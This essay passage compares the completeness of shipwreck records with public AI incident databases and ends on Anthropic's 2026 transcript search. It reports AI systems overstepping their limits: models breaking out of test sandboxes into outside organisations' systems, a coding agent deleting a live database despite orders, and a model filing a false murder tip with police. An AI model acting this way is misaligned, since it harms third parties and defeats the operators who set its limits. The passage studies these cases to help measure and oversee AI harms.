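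Depth has a similar effect, since recreational divers rarely go below 30 or 40 metres. Parker knew the depth of 833 Mediterranean sites, and only 47 of them, about 6%, were deeper than 60 metres. But deep wrecks are often the best preserved. Among the wrecks whose condition he knew, 16 of the 22 below 60 metres were in what he called perfect condition, compared with 29 of the 277 in less than 15 metres of water.

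Researchers have since reached more of these places. *Shipwrecks Database* (Strauss, Wilson and Flohr, 2017), the Oxford project's published list, puts the number of wrecks discovered since 1992 at around 600. Submarines and remotely operated vehicles found some of them in deep water, and construction workers found others on land that had once been harbour. The compilers searched journals and other literature published up to 2009 and warn that the list certainly has omissions.

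Some known wrecks were missing from Parker's catalogue because the authorities had not published them. He had heard that Croatia's archives listed 600 underwater sites, about 90 of them published, and that a Greek government department had recorded 1,000 wrecks, of which he knew about 80. Publication can also be slow. An expedition documented three deep Byzantine wrecks off Knidos, in south-west Turkey, between 2010 and 2012. Greek Reporter's *Byzantine Shipwrecks Reveal Lost Sea Routes Linking the Aegean and Black Sea* (2026) describes a study of them that came out well over a decade later.

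Adding entries can introduce errors. When Reinfeld compiled 80 wrecks off Lycia, she found that some wrecks reported as new had already been published, but vague locations had hidden the duplication. Other researchers had classed single jars or anchorages as shipwrecks. She judged that the occasional mistakes in the large databases did not alter the overall picture.

Uneven searching changes the shape of the curve because coasts have different histories. In Parker's catalogue, 87% of wrecks off Mediterranean France are Roman, compared with 34% off Turkey. Together, his 282 French and 63 Turkish wrecks are about 77% Roman. If divers had found as many wrecks off Turkey as off France, in the same proportions, the figure would be about 60%. Much of the curve therefore reflects trade in the western Mediterranean rather than in the Mediterranean as a whole.

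The shortage of wrecks from North Africa matters most for the second century AD, when exports from the region were growing. Archaeologists are likely to find ships carrying these exports only if they sank near their destination. Parker noted that amphorae from Tripolitania, in modern Libya, are fairly common on land but turned up as cargo in only two of his wrecks. As with barrels, this is a good reason to distrust the second-century fall in wreck numbers, but it isn't enough to correct the count, because nobody knows how thoroughly people have searched the African coast.

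Parker thought that careful comparison could compensate for such distortions. His example was southern France, which has a great many wrecks from the last two centuries BC and very few from the late Roman period. Since both groups come from the same coast, differences in the popularity of diving cannot explain the contrast. But Gaul also has some of the strongest evidence for barrels, and the comparison does not account for cargoes carried in them, which rarely leave a trace.

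### Asking about cargoes instead

Justin Leidwanger, an archaeologist who works on the coast of Turkey, thought that counting wrecks by century wasted much of the evidence. *From Time Capsules to Networks* (Leidwanger 2017) combines a count of 54 wrecks off south-west Turkey with a network analysis of their cargoes. He drew a line from each wreck to each region that had supplied its cargo, with thicker lines for larger shares. Unlike a bar chart of wrecks, the resulting diagram shows which places had trading links.

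Early surveys off Turkey concentrated on well-preserved hulls and on periods with few known wrecks, so many Roman sites received only a brief note. In *Revisiting Roman and Late Antique Shipwreck Cargos off the Southwest Anatolian Coast*, Leidwanger (2025) later re-examined 12 of these sites, using finds that had spent decades in a museum storeroom, and added 58 others from nearby Turkish and Greek waters. He spread their dates by Wilson's method and compared the result with 1,424 wrecks from the whole Mediterranean.

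The regional curve has two peaks, one in the first century BC and a higher one that begins in the fifth century AD, when the Mediterranean total was declining. The cargoes also changed. In the earlier period, most of the identifiable jars came from nearby places such as Rhodes, Kos and Knidos. In the later period, they came mainly from Cyprus, Cilicia on the southern coast of Turkey, the Levant and the Black Sea. Leidwanger connected the change with supplies for Constantinople and the army. Separating the regions changed the historical conclusion because it revealed a period of growth in the east that the Mediterranean total had hidden.

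In *Reconstructing a Maritime Past*, Harpster (2023) also uses the contents of wrecks to study movement. He uses what was on board each ship to map the area in which it had probably travelled, then overlays the areas to see where traffic was densest.

Researchers can study cargoes without knowing the total number of ships, provided that local and long-distance wrecks were about equally likely to survive and be found. But the samples can be very small. For the third century AD, Leidwanger had only two closely dated wrecks in his region. One carried jars from the Adriatic and elsewhere in the Aegean, and the other carried a lead sarcophagus and thousands of coins that were possibly soldiers' pay.

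His sources are also nearly all pottery. Divers had raised 41 identifiable pieces from the 12 re-examined wrecks, between one and nine from each, and had mostly chosen jars that represented the visible cargo. A network built from such finds can show wine shipments from Cyprus or Cilicia, but it would not include a ship that left Lycia with cedar and gilded sandals.

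## Ships known from archives: measuring how many wrecks are found

Nobody kept a list of the ships that sank in the Roman Mediterranean, so historians cannot work out what share of them divers have found. But Spanish officials wrote reports on the ships Spain lost in the Americas, and many of those reports are still in the archives. Researchers can use them to draw up a reference list of losses without searching the seabed.

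### The Spanish inventory

Carlos León Amores, an underwater archaeologist, led a team that spent five years compiling such a list for Spain's culture ministry. The press reported the results in 2019. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Spain Is Seeking to Catalog All of Its Historic Shipwrecks*, the inventory contains 681 ships lost in the Caribbean and off the southern Atlantic coast of the United States, with more than 50,000 deaths. The earliest is Columbus's *Santa María*, which hit a sandbar near modern Haiti in 1492, and the latest is the *Plutón*, which the US Navy sank off Cuba in 1898.

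Cuba has the most losses, with 249. OnCuba News reports 153 for the Atlantic coast of the United States and nearby islands, and 150 for "Old Florida", a region that stretched from Texas to Georgia. Panama has 66, and The Local reports 63 for Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic share. The five figures total 681.

Divernet's *Wreck archives surprise Spanish researchers* reports that storms and hurricanes caused 91.2% of the losses. Another 4.3% of the ships ran onto reefs or had other navigational problems, and 1.4% sank in naval battles. Pirates accounted for less than 1%, which surprised the researchers. Judging the dangers of the Caribbean from famous stories would give badly wrong proportions.

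The percentages are uncertain because the documents do not always give a cause. Shipwrecks.es' *Statistics* covers 150 ships from a later version of the inventory, most of them lost off the United States and the Bahamas. The cause is known for only 103 ships, and weather sank 101 of them, or 98%. If weather sank none of the other 47, its share of all 150 losses would be 67%. The true figure is probably much closer to 98%, since a storm that drowned everyone aboard would have left nobody to explain the loss.

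### From a list to a percentage

*El País*, as quoted in The Cuban History's *CUBA Takes First Place in Sites of Spanish Ships Sunken with Treasures*, reported that 23% of the documented wrecks had archaeological evidence. In other words, there are known remains for about 157 of the 681 ships and none for the other 524. The calculation is

completeness = listed ships with known remains ÷ all listed ships = 157 ÷ 681 = 23%

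León Amores later said that more than 65 Spanish ships sank off the coasts of the Dominican Republic and that only about a dozen of the wrecks are known (Europa Press, 2024). Twelve out of 65 is 18%, and the real share is slightly lower because more than 65 ships sank. At the overall rate of 23%, 15 of the 65 would be known. That difference of about three ships is too small to show that people have searched Dominican waters less thoroughly than the rest.

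These calculations work because the inventory's compilers used archives, so they could include ships that left nothing on the seabed. If they had started from divers' reports, every ship on the list would have had known remains, and the calculated completeness would have been 100%. Checking a database of AI incidents against the newspapers its editors used to compile it would produce the same meaningless result.

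The overall figure can also hide large differences between ships. León told reporters that researchers had investigated the most famous wrecks but knew "absolutely nothing" about a huge number of others, according to Archaeology Magazine. Suppose that 100 of the 681 ships are famous and 80 of those have known remains. Only 77 of the other 581, or 13%, would then have known remains. Dividing those 77 by the overall rate of 23% would give an estimate of about 335 obscure wrecks, far below the 581 in the example.

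The 23% is the share of documented losses that someone has matched with remains. A document may place a loss only off a certain cape, although some reports described the inventory as a treasure map with the exact location of almost 700 ships. Some wrecks that divers have seen may belong to ships on the list without anyone having identified them.

### What the archives leave out

Spanish archives mainly cover Spanish ships. Researchers working for BOEM, the US agency that manages offshore energy, searched archives for ships from the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries that might have sunk in the deepest parts of the Gulf of Mexico. They found nine Spanish losses in the main colonial archive in Seville, then six French ships and one English ship in an archive in Aix-en-Provence. Searching only the Seville archive would have found nine of these 16 ships, or 56%, and there may be others that neither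 archive mentions.

Small boats are probably missing too. Shipwrecks.es gives the type of 107 ships, of which 36 were galleons and eight were small boats. There were almost certainly more small boats than galleons in these waters. Small boats made fewer dangerous ocean crossings, which may explain part of the imbalance, but officials also had more reason to write a report when a ship carrying the king's silver disappeared.

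Smugglers avoided officials altogether, and even on registered ships people hid some of the cargo. When the *San José* ran aground, it had so much undeclared cargo on board that officials needed a second list. Owners said they had forgotten to declare their goods, had run out of time or had been ill. One Franciscan argued that he did not have to register his gold and silver because he wasn't going to Spain. The *Guadalupe* and the *Tolosa*, which sank off the Dominican Republic in 1724, had more than 600 undeclared glass vessels hidden on board. Archaeologists also learned about the illegal trade on the *Kennemerland* from undeclared goods on the seabed. Archives and wrecks can therefore fill gaps in each other, although a smuggler's boat that sank and rotted is missing from both.

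These omissions mean that 23% is probably too high an estimate for all the ships that sank, because documents help people find wrecks. In 1631, for instance, the *San José de Panamá* hit a shoal that is still named after it, and researchers have found sailing directions with a map of the spot. Searchers therefore know where to start looking for that ship and what to call any wreckage they find, but they have neither advantage with an undocumented ship.

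The list has also grown. In *Hundidos* (León Amores, 2026), the inventory's director puts the number of Spanish ships wrecked off the Americas between 1492 and 1898 at more than a thousand. The 157 located wrecks come from the area that the team covered first, while the later work added other coasts, including 65 wrecks off Mexico. Dividing 157 by the new total gives 16%, but this doesn't mean completeness has dropped, because the two numbers have to cover the same places, years and kinds of ship.

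The list is unpublished, according to Smithsonian Magazine, so other researchers have to rely on the ministry's totals and cannot check them ship by ship. Spain has a good reason to keep the locations secret, because it wants to protect the wrecks from treasure hunters.

### Warships that disappeared from the Java Sea

The Spanish inventory can't show why 524 ships have no known remains. Some may lie undiscovered under sand, and others may have rotted away or been salvaged centuries ago. Researchers need an earlier record of the wreck itself to tell whether it was removed or is still undiscovered.

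Such a record existed for three Dutch warships in the Java Sea. Japanese forces torpedoed the cruisers *De Ruyter* and *Java* and the destroyer *Kortenaer* on 27 February 1942, killing 915 men. For 60 years, people knew only roughly where the ships were, from survivors' accounts. An Australian diving team found the two cruisers in December 2002 and the destroyer in 2004 (Manders, de Hoop and colleagues, *Battle of the Java Sea*, 2021). In 2008 other visitors filmed the cruisers, which were still well preserved.

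In November 2016 the divers who had discovered the wrecks returned to prepare for the battle's 75th anniversary. They found large hollows in the seabed, lumps of clay and some scraps of metal where the cruisers had been. They also visited the sites of other Allied ships lost in the battle and the days after. Dutch and Indonesian archaeologists surveyed the three Dutch sites in 2019 with sonar, a magnetometer and a remotely operated vehicle. The table uses their estimates for the Dutch ships and the divers' 2016 observations for the others.

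| Ship | Type | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| *De Ruyter* | Dutch cruiser | Less than 5%, in pieces up to about 10 metres long |
| *Java* | Dutch cruiser | At most 5%, much of it under sand |
| *Kortenaer* | Dutch destroyer | 10–15%, mainly one badly dented section |
| *Exeter* | British cruiser | No wreck, but some human remains |
| *Encounter* | British destroyer | Several small sections, the largest 17 metres long |
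| *Electra* | British destroyer | Relatively intact, but corroded and partly salvaged |
| *Perch* | US submarine | No wreck |

These are rough estimates. Live Science's *In Photos*, which covers the 2016 expedition, describes the *Electra* as only partly surviving, while Manders and colleagues call it relatively intact. Both descriptions could fit a ship that had lost some of its metal. The 2019 team found more of the *De Ruyter* than the divers' report had led them to expect, but still less than a twentieth of the ship.

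The hollows were strong evidence of removal because people had previously seen wrecks there. Pacific Wrecks' *Sonar image of the indent in the sea floor* shows a similar mark where the *Exeter* had been. An empty hollow alone could mean that a ship had rested there, but it wouldn't identify the ship or rule out another cause. In February 2017, Dutch and Indonesian experts compared the divers' positions, photographs, video and sonar data with material from earlier dives. They concluded that the sites were the same and that someone had systematically salvaged all three wrecks.

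Without the earlier dives, people could easily have blamed the wrecks' absence on a mistake about where the ships had sunk. Naval officers had recorded the positions of the *De Ruyter* and the *Java* the wrong way round. An expedition that relied on those records, first arrived in 2016 and found only clay would have had good reason to keep looking elsewhere. Even the experienced team thought it needed proof that it had gone to the right places, and brought up a wine bottle, a valve and three shell cases.

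The 2008 film shows both cruisers in place, and they were gone by November 2016, so salvors must have removed most of the metal in those eight years. More frequent surveys would have dated the salvage more precisely and might have allowed someone to intervene. The discoverers had announced their finds publicly but never formally reported them to either government, and for years neither government did anything to protect the wrecks.

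The investigators never identified who took the wrecks. Salvors told them that only large professional equipment could have broken up the ships and lifted the pieces from 70 metres down. Indonesian officials found nothing suspicious in the records of nearby ports. Witnesses said they had seen people rebury the sailors' bones in a cemetery, but military specialists found that the bones there were from animals.

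Surveying what is left of the wrecks creates a baseline for the future, but *Field Assessment Java Sea*, by Manders, de Hoop and Adhityatama, puts the cost of the 2019 work at €197,620, including €182,125 to hire the ship. A baseline for AI records could be much cheaper. If a company published a daily count of the transcripts it held, outsiders could tell, without reading any of them, when a large number had disappeared. They would still need to know the company's retention periods to tell routine deletion from something more worrying.

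### Using shipwrecks to count hurricanes

Records of lost ships can also be useful without finding the wrecks. In *Shipwreck Rates Reveal Caribbean Tropical Cyclone Response to Past Radiative Forcing*, Trouet, Harley and Dominguez-Delmas (2016) used Spanish shipwrecks to study storms from before modern weather records. They used ships' logs and other documents to list 657 ships that sank in the Caribbean during the hurricane season between 1495 and 1825. According to Hakai Magazine, they included only ships lost to storms or for unknown reasons.

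The number of ships at sea changed over time, so a simple count of wrecks would have been misleading. The team therefore compared the number of wrecks with the number of Spanish ships in the Caribbean at the time, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Are 500 years of shipwrecks the key to forecasting hurricanes?*.

They also counted the years in each decade with more than one wreck, instead of adding up all the wrecks. In a simple total, the 1733 hurricane that sank a fleet of 15 ships in the Florida Keys would count 15 times as much as a storm that sank one ship. Counting years prevents this, but the result still depends on traffic, so the comparison with traffic is still necessary. If each ship has an independent 1% chance of sinking in a given year, the chance that more than one will sink is 26% with 100 ships at sea, but under 3% with 25.

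The team found that storm activity was 75% lower between 1645 and 1715, when the sun was unusually inactive, than at other times. To check that wrecks were a reasonable measure of storms, they compared them with the growth rings of pine trees on Big Pine Key in Florida. A hurricane strips branches and needles from a tree, which then grows less that year and the next, leaving narrow rings. More Spanish ships had sunk in years when the rings indicated storms. This check was independent because tree growth did not depend on how many ships were sailing or how carefully clerks recorded the losses.

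The trees are a weak check on the quiet period itself, however. The tree rings in the team's published data, *Caribbean 500 Year Shipwreck Frequency and Tree Growth Suppression Data* (2016), start in 1707, so they cover only the last nine of those 71 years. There is only one tree until 1720, and never more than 13 before the wreck series ends in 1825. Some individual storms match poor growth. Both trees available for 1733, the year of the disaster in the Keys, grew poorly that year and the next. After a hurricane sank 60 ships in Havana harbour in 1810, five of the 11 trees grew poorly in 1811. But poor growth was common enough that a few such matches could be luck, so the comparison over more than a century is better evidence.

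A stalagmite from Belize complicates the result. *Persistent northward North Atlantic tropical cyclone track migration* uses its chemistry to reconstruct 450 years of storms and finds that storm activity in the western Caribbean peaked around 1650, near the start of the period when few Spanish ships were sinking. Both results could be right if storms hit Belize but missed the main Spanish routes. The stalagmite study suggests that storm tracks have since shifted north-east, but this may not explain the whole difference. Trouet accepted that coincidence, wars or advances in technology could never be fully ruled out as explanations for the drop in wrecks.

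## Public AI incident databases and what reaches them

Spanish officials had to report the loss of a royal ship, but no one has to report most AI failures. The public record of these failures consists mainly of databases compiled from news stories. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers and editors, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which the OECD runs with software.

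### Volunteers and software

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, modeling it on aviation's accident records. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article but sometimes a court filing, an academic paper or a social media post. Editors decide whether it describes a new incident, belongs with an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. They accept any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, so the database includes near misses and unproven claims.

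In spring 2026 the database held 1,460 incidents, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Isaak Mengesha and colleagues. It had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors and the rest anonymous. Most contributors seem to submit stories they happen to read, although some search for them. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that most people had submitted only one report, while a handful had submitted hundreds. The most active were current or former editors.

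AIM is almost entirely automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM takes the roughly 1,000 groups a day that concern AI. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The software then classifies each article and changes the group's label if most of its articles point to a different one. Another model writes a summary and compares it with the ten most similar entries to decide whether the event is new. The software continues to add articles to the entry for four days.

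This produces far more entries. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the spring, and by mid-September 2026 the OECD's *AIM* website listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards combined.

### What each method gets wrong

The four-day window can split one event into several entries. A lawsuit or an investigation may bring a story back into the news months later, and the OECD warns that the software will probably treat the new articles as a separate event. Splitting can also happen within days. Entries dated 10 and 11 September 2026 appear to describe the same Anthropic report on misuse of its models.

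The software also combines unrelated stories, as in another September entry that joins a security breach by OpenAI's agents to a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Some of the hazards AIM records are only opinions. It logged one when the head of the Australian bank ANZ warned about job losses and social instability, and another when a cryptocurrency developer and an investor disagreed about whether AI would crash Bitcoin.

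The raw total is therefore a poor count of harmful events. *Whose Risks Count?* took AIM's records as of 8 September, removed those without harm and merged duplicates. This left 6,129 incidents that it had not already found in the AI Incident Database or the AIAAIC Repository, a third collection, compiled by hand.

Human editors make fewer duplicates, but what they record depends on where they look. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AI Incident Database gained 148 incidents between May and July 2026, up 37% from the 108 that an earlier roundup by Atherton gave for November to January. But at least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, where Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election and searched back through the local press for cases that foreign media had missed. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland that happened almost five years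 earlier, in June 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Parker's catalogue was similarly skewed toward coasts where amateur divers liked to swim.

Editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and some of the children went into foster care. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) ask whether this was one incident or a separate one for each family. The database has a single entry for the case. If each family counted as a separate incident, the same record would look much less complete, even though it contained the same information.

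Because the databases use such different methods, their coverage of the same subject can differ greatly. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They removed duplicates, so the AI Incident Database may have contained more than 47 of the cases, but AIM was their main source.

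### Six stages

The six filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe are stages that an incident must pass in turn to reach a public database.

| Stage | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone could notice it |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and the record survives |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it |
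| Capture | The database picks up the report |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition |

"What survives of AI incidents" considers an incident likely to reach a public database when it is sudden, dramatic and plainly due to AI, and when the victim speaks English and has the means to complain. One example is an American chatbot that produces something shocking, which spreads online and leads the company to issue a statement. A fatal self-driving car crash is also likely to be recorded, because a regulator investigates it.

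At the other extreme, they describe a credit-scoring model in a country where English is not the main language. It penalises people from certain postcodes, but the harm to each person is small and nobody affected can afford to sue. No journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. Algorithmic bias cases that reach court, incidents that academics find through surveys, and terrorism cases that governments keep quiet fall between the two extremes.

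These ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured how many incidents pass each stage. But there are six stages here, compared with four in the earlier example of sudden and slow harms, so even a slightly smaller difference at each stage produces a wider overall gap. A harm with a 90% chance of passing each stage has a 53% chance (0.9^6) of reaching the database, while one with a 50% chance at each stage has a 1.6% chance (0.5^6). If both harms were equally common, the database would contain about 34 cases of the first for each case of the second.

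Improving a single stage would do little to close that gap. If a new law raised the second harm's chance of disclosure from 50% to 90% and changed nothing else, the share reaching the database would rise from 1.6% to 2.8%. The law would be worthwhile, but most cases would still be lost at the other five stages.

The Kosovo incidents show that an incident can pass most of the stages and still be missing from the database. Local journalists had noticed the videos, attributed them to AI and published reports, so the incidents had reached the capture stage. The incidents entered the database only because an editor went looking for them.

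### Six cases and 4 million conversations

Mengesha and colleagues tested their approach on a harm they expected the databases to miss. They asked how many conversations in a year involved a US user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraging them or failing to discourage them.

For 2025, a language model found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database. Six described individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three reported safety tests, and three were general stories about many users. The model found 77 matches in AIM, but after the researchers removed general stories and duplicates, only three individual cases remained, involving four instances of harm.

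Their separate estimate of the total was about 4 million conversations. It started from OpenAI's statement in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The calculation for each week was roughly

conversations with a poor response = US chatbot users × 0.15% × share of responses that were poor

The researchers estimated the number of users from ChatGPT's weekly total, which was about 850 million in December 2025. They assumed that 18% of these users, or 153 million, were in the United States, then used shares of web traffic to scale that figure up to include other chatbots. This gave about 243 million weekly US users, and 0.15% of that is about 365,000.

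They used OpenAI's tests of successive models to estimate the share of poor responses at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. The December figures imply about 29,000 conversations a week with a poor response. The estimated total for the year is about 12 million relevant conversations, 4 million of them with a poor response.

Several of the estimate's assumptions are shaky. It assumes that all chatbots behave like ChatGPT and that American users resemble users elsewhere. It counts a person once a week, however many conversations they have, and may count one long conversation twice. OpenAI also tested its models on what it called challenging conversations, so the estimate is too high if ordinary ones went wrong less often. But older models tended to get worse during long conversations, which could make the estimate too low.

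The 60% figure matters most because, with steady growth in users, about four-fifths of the year's total comes from the months before August. If the true share of poor responses in those months was 30%, the total would be about 2.4 million. The researchers allowed for an error of a factor of two in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 8 million.

Even a perfect estimate would not show how complete the databases are, because the estimate and the databases cover different things. The individual cases involve people in crisis, and are often known because a family went to court. The estimate is of conversations in which a chatbot responded badly, whatever happened afterwards. Dividing six by 4 million would be like dividing the number of known wrecks by the number of voyages.

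To calculate completeness, we would need to know how many of those conversations contributed to the kind of harm that the databases record. If one in 10,000 contributed to a death or serious injury, there were 400 such cases, and a record of six is 1.5% complete. If the rate was one in 500,000, there were eight cases, and the same record is 75% complete. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. The comparison does show that the databases contain almost none of the poor responses themselves, which is unsurprising because most happen in private and nobody reports them.

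### What the records leave out

Database entries on AI incidents often lack the facts needed to explain them. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 events involving AI agents. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and required a supporting quotation for each entry. They wanted to record how safeguards had performed, but the sources lacked this information in 390 of the 487 cases, or 80%. They could not establish what level of access the agent's tools had for any entry.

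Researchers can't judge safeguards from the registry because companies seldom announce that a control worked. If a confirmation prompt stops 99 dangerous actions and lets one through, the public may hear only about the one. A researcher who relied on the published cases would conclude that the prompt always fails.

The registry's contents also depend heavily on who publishes. Among 336 entries in which a generative AI system took the action itself, 24% involved harm to a real person or organisation, and most of the others were demonstrations or vulnerabilities that researchers had reported. Excluding entries from one security research website raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents,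 and so has an interest in how people see the problem.

Companies could fill some of these gaps, but they rarely do. Since 2023, the editors of the AI Incident Database have marked reports in which a developer or user of the system publicly responds to an incident. Only 5.8% of the incidents added between then and March 2025 had such a report, according to Richards and colleagues.

Financial filings show a similar reluctance. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be held liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* compared these filings with 1,901 incidents from the public databases. The test was generous, because a company passed if it had warned of the same general type of risk, even if it never mentioned the incident. For half of the incidents (950), no company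 involved had disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

Whether the filings covered a harm depended on who suffered it. They failed to cover 33% of incidents in which a system malfunctioned, made errors or came under attack, but 98% of harms to society such as disinformation and the concentration of power. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned of the first type of risk but not the second. An injured user may sue, whereas harm to a country's press may never cost the company anything. Omitting such a harm isn't necessarily illegal, since the filing rules exist to protect investors.

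The 1.7% is a share of the 1,901 incidents that had already reached a public database, mostly through the press. It leaves out incidents known only to the company, so the share of all known incidents that companies disclose could be lower. The study also excludes companies that were not registered with the commission, including OpenAI, which the databases linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

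Paeth and colleagues, who include editors of the AI Incident Database, think some uncertainty is unavoidable. They distinguish facts that are unavailable to an editor, such as a company's internal configuration, from facts that nobody can obtain. A company may never have logged the relevant activity, or someone may have destroyed the log. It can also be impossible to establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. Compulsory reporting would help with facts that a company holds, but not with facts that nobody can obtain. Paeth and colleagues recommend labelling what is uncertain. One classification scheme used with the database marks each technical cause as either known or potential, so anyone who later counts the entries can tell guesses from established facts.

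### Advice from the database's founder

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build their own databases and share the contents, but eight years later this has largely not happened. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames legal incentives. A company that writes a frank account of how its product hurt someone may have to hand it to the victim's lawyers. The risk became more obvious in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information without words like "harm" and "incident".

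In June 2026 he advised companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements, without increasing the companies' liability. This could make products safer and might lead to more incidents being detected and recorded. But it would not necessarily add to the public record, because the accounts would stay inside the company.

McGregor advised governments to begin with security incidents. Governments already have systems for sharing software vulnerabilities, and companies generally accept that sharing benefits them too. Collecting evidence of harm to customers is politically harder because it could expose powerful companies to lawsuits. The proposal seems realistic, but it would introduce a new bias. If governments record attacks on AI systems years before they record other failures, attacks will appear to make up a larger share of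 the problem than they do. McGregor also suggested that governments clearly label such collections as security data, which would at least warn readers.

### Using a biased record

A critic might say that databases with so many gaps are useless, or even harmful if people mistake news coverage for the frequency of harm. The OECD has partly accepted the second point. Its working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes and describes how each theme's share of media coverage changed, without treating these shifts as changes in the amount of harm.

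Mengesha, McGregor and colleagues argue that a database still provides a lower bound, because so many incidents go unreported that even a list with some duplicates probably contains fewer than happened. This is reasonable for AI harms as a whole but can fail for a narrow question. The 77 matches in AIM did not establish a minimum of 77 individual cases of self-harm, because only three were left after checking. A count is a safe minimum only after someone has confirmed that the entries are separate events of the right kind.

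A lower bound can also be too low to help much. The handful of individual cases barely affected the estimate of 4 million conversations. A lower bound is more useful for rare and serious harms, where a few confirmed cases are enough to show that the harm can happen. Government staff the team interviewed said that even a minimum figure would help them assess risks.

The details of recorded incidents are useful even when the totals are not. Richards and colleagues compared similar incidents that did and did not draw a response. They found that many incidents involving large technology companies received little or no formal response, even when the same company had built and operated the system. Deepfakes by unknown people, with nobody obvious to hold responsible, produced the strongest demands for new laws. The researchers needed the database to find these patterns, and they caution that the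 patterns may not hold for all AI incidents.

Kumar and colleagues used their registry to look for gaps in InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents. In every test, an attacker hides an instruction in material that the agent reads. But the registry contains 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. An agent could pass all 1,054 tests and still do the same. Developers can act on this gap without knowing how many other databases agents have deleted.

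## Anthropic's search of its own transcripts in 2026

Most entries in public databases exist because someone outside the company noticed a problem. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched its own stored transcripts and found incidents that outsiders had not noticed. It started looking after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test and into another company's systems. Anthropic found that Claude models had also reached the real systems of outside organisations, without permission, during security tests that should have had no internet access.

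Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes the first search. The company began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents. On 27 July it notified the three affected organisations and Irregular, the outside company whose test environments were involved.

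The search covered 141,006 evaluation runs. A run is a single session in which a model works on a set task and software logs its actions (Fortune, 2026). The three incidents occurred across six runs, because one model had attacked the same organisation in four of them. That is about one run in 23,500, but it isn't a failure rate for Claude, because Anthropic had selected runs in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, and in many of them the model may never have done so.

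### The batch that the first search missed

The 141,006 runs did not include every test with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) explains that the company relied on AI agents for the July search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and was preparing to review the incidents. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

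This incident may have been as easy to recognise as the other three. The first search missed it because nobody had looked at that batch.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. They included all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, many evaluations unrelated to security, and records from training. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

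The search was large and found nothing new, which suggests that the serious incidents were confined to a few tests. All four known incidents came from tests built by Irregular, and in each a configuration error had left internet access open. But about 472 million transcripts went no further than the first stage, so the search would have missed any incident that left no recognisable sign of internet access. Finding the four known incidents again tested the method, but only on a very small sample.

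Anthropic also could not find incidents in transcripts that other people held. On 4 August, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post from 31 August, acknowledges this case, but the company does not include it in its count of four.

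The count also leaves out milder cases, which Anthropic reported on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories and describes their real-world effect as minimal. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a police web form to submit an invented tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Bot Mutiny's news article *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates the tip to 18 July, before the September report. Anthropic's September statement that it had found no other cases as severe therefore did not rule out milder ones. A researcher counting near misses would need to include those too.

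### Months in storage

Anthropic could find these events months later because it had kept the transcripts.

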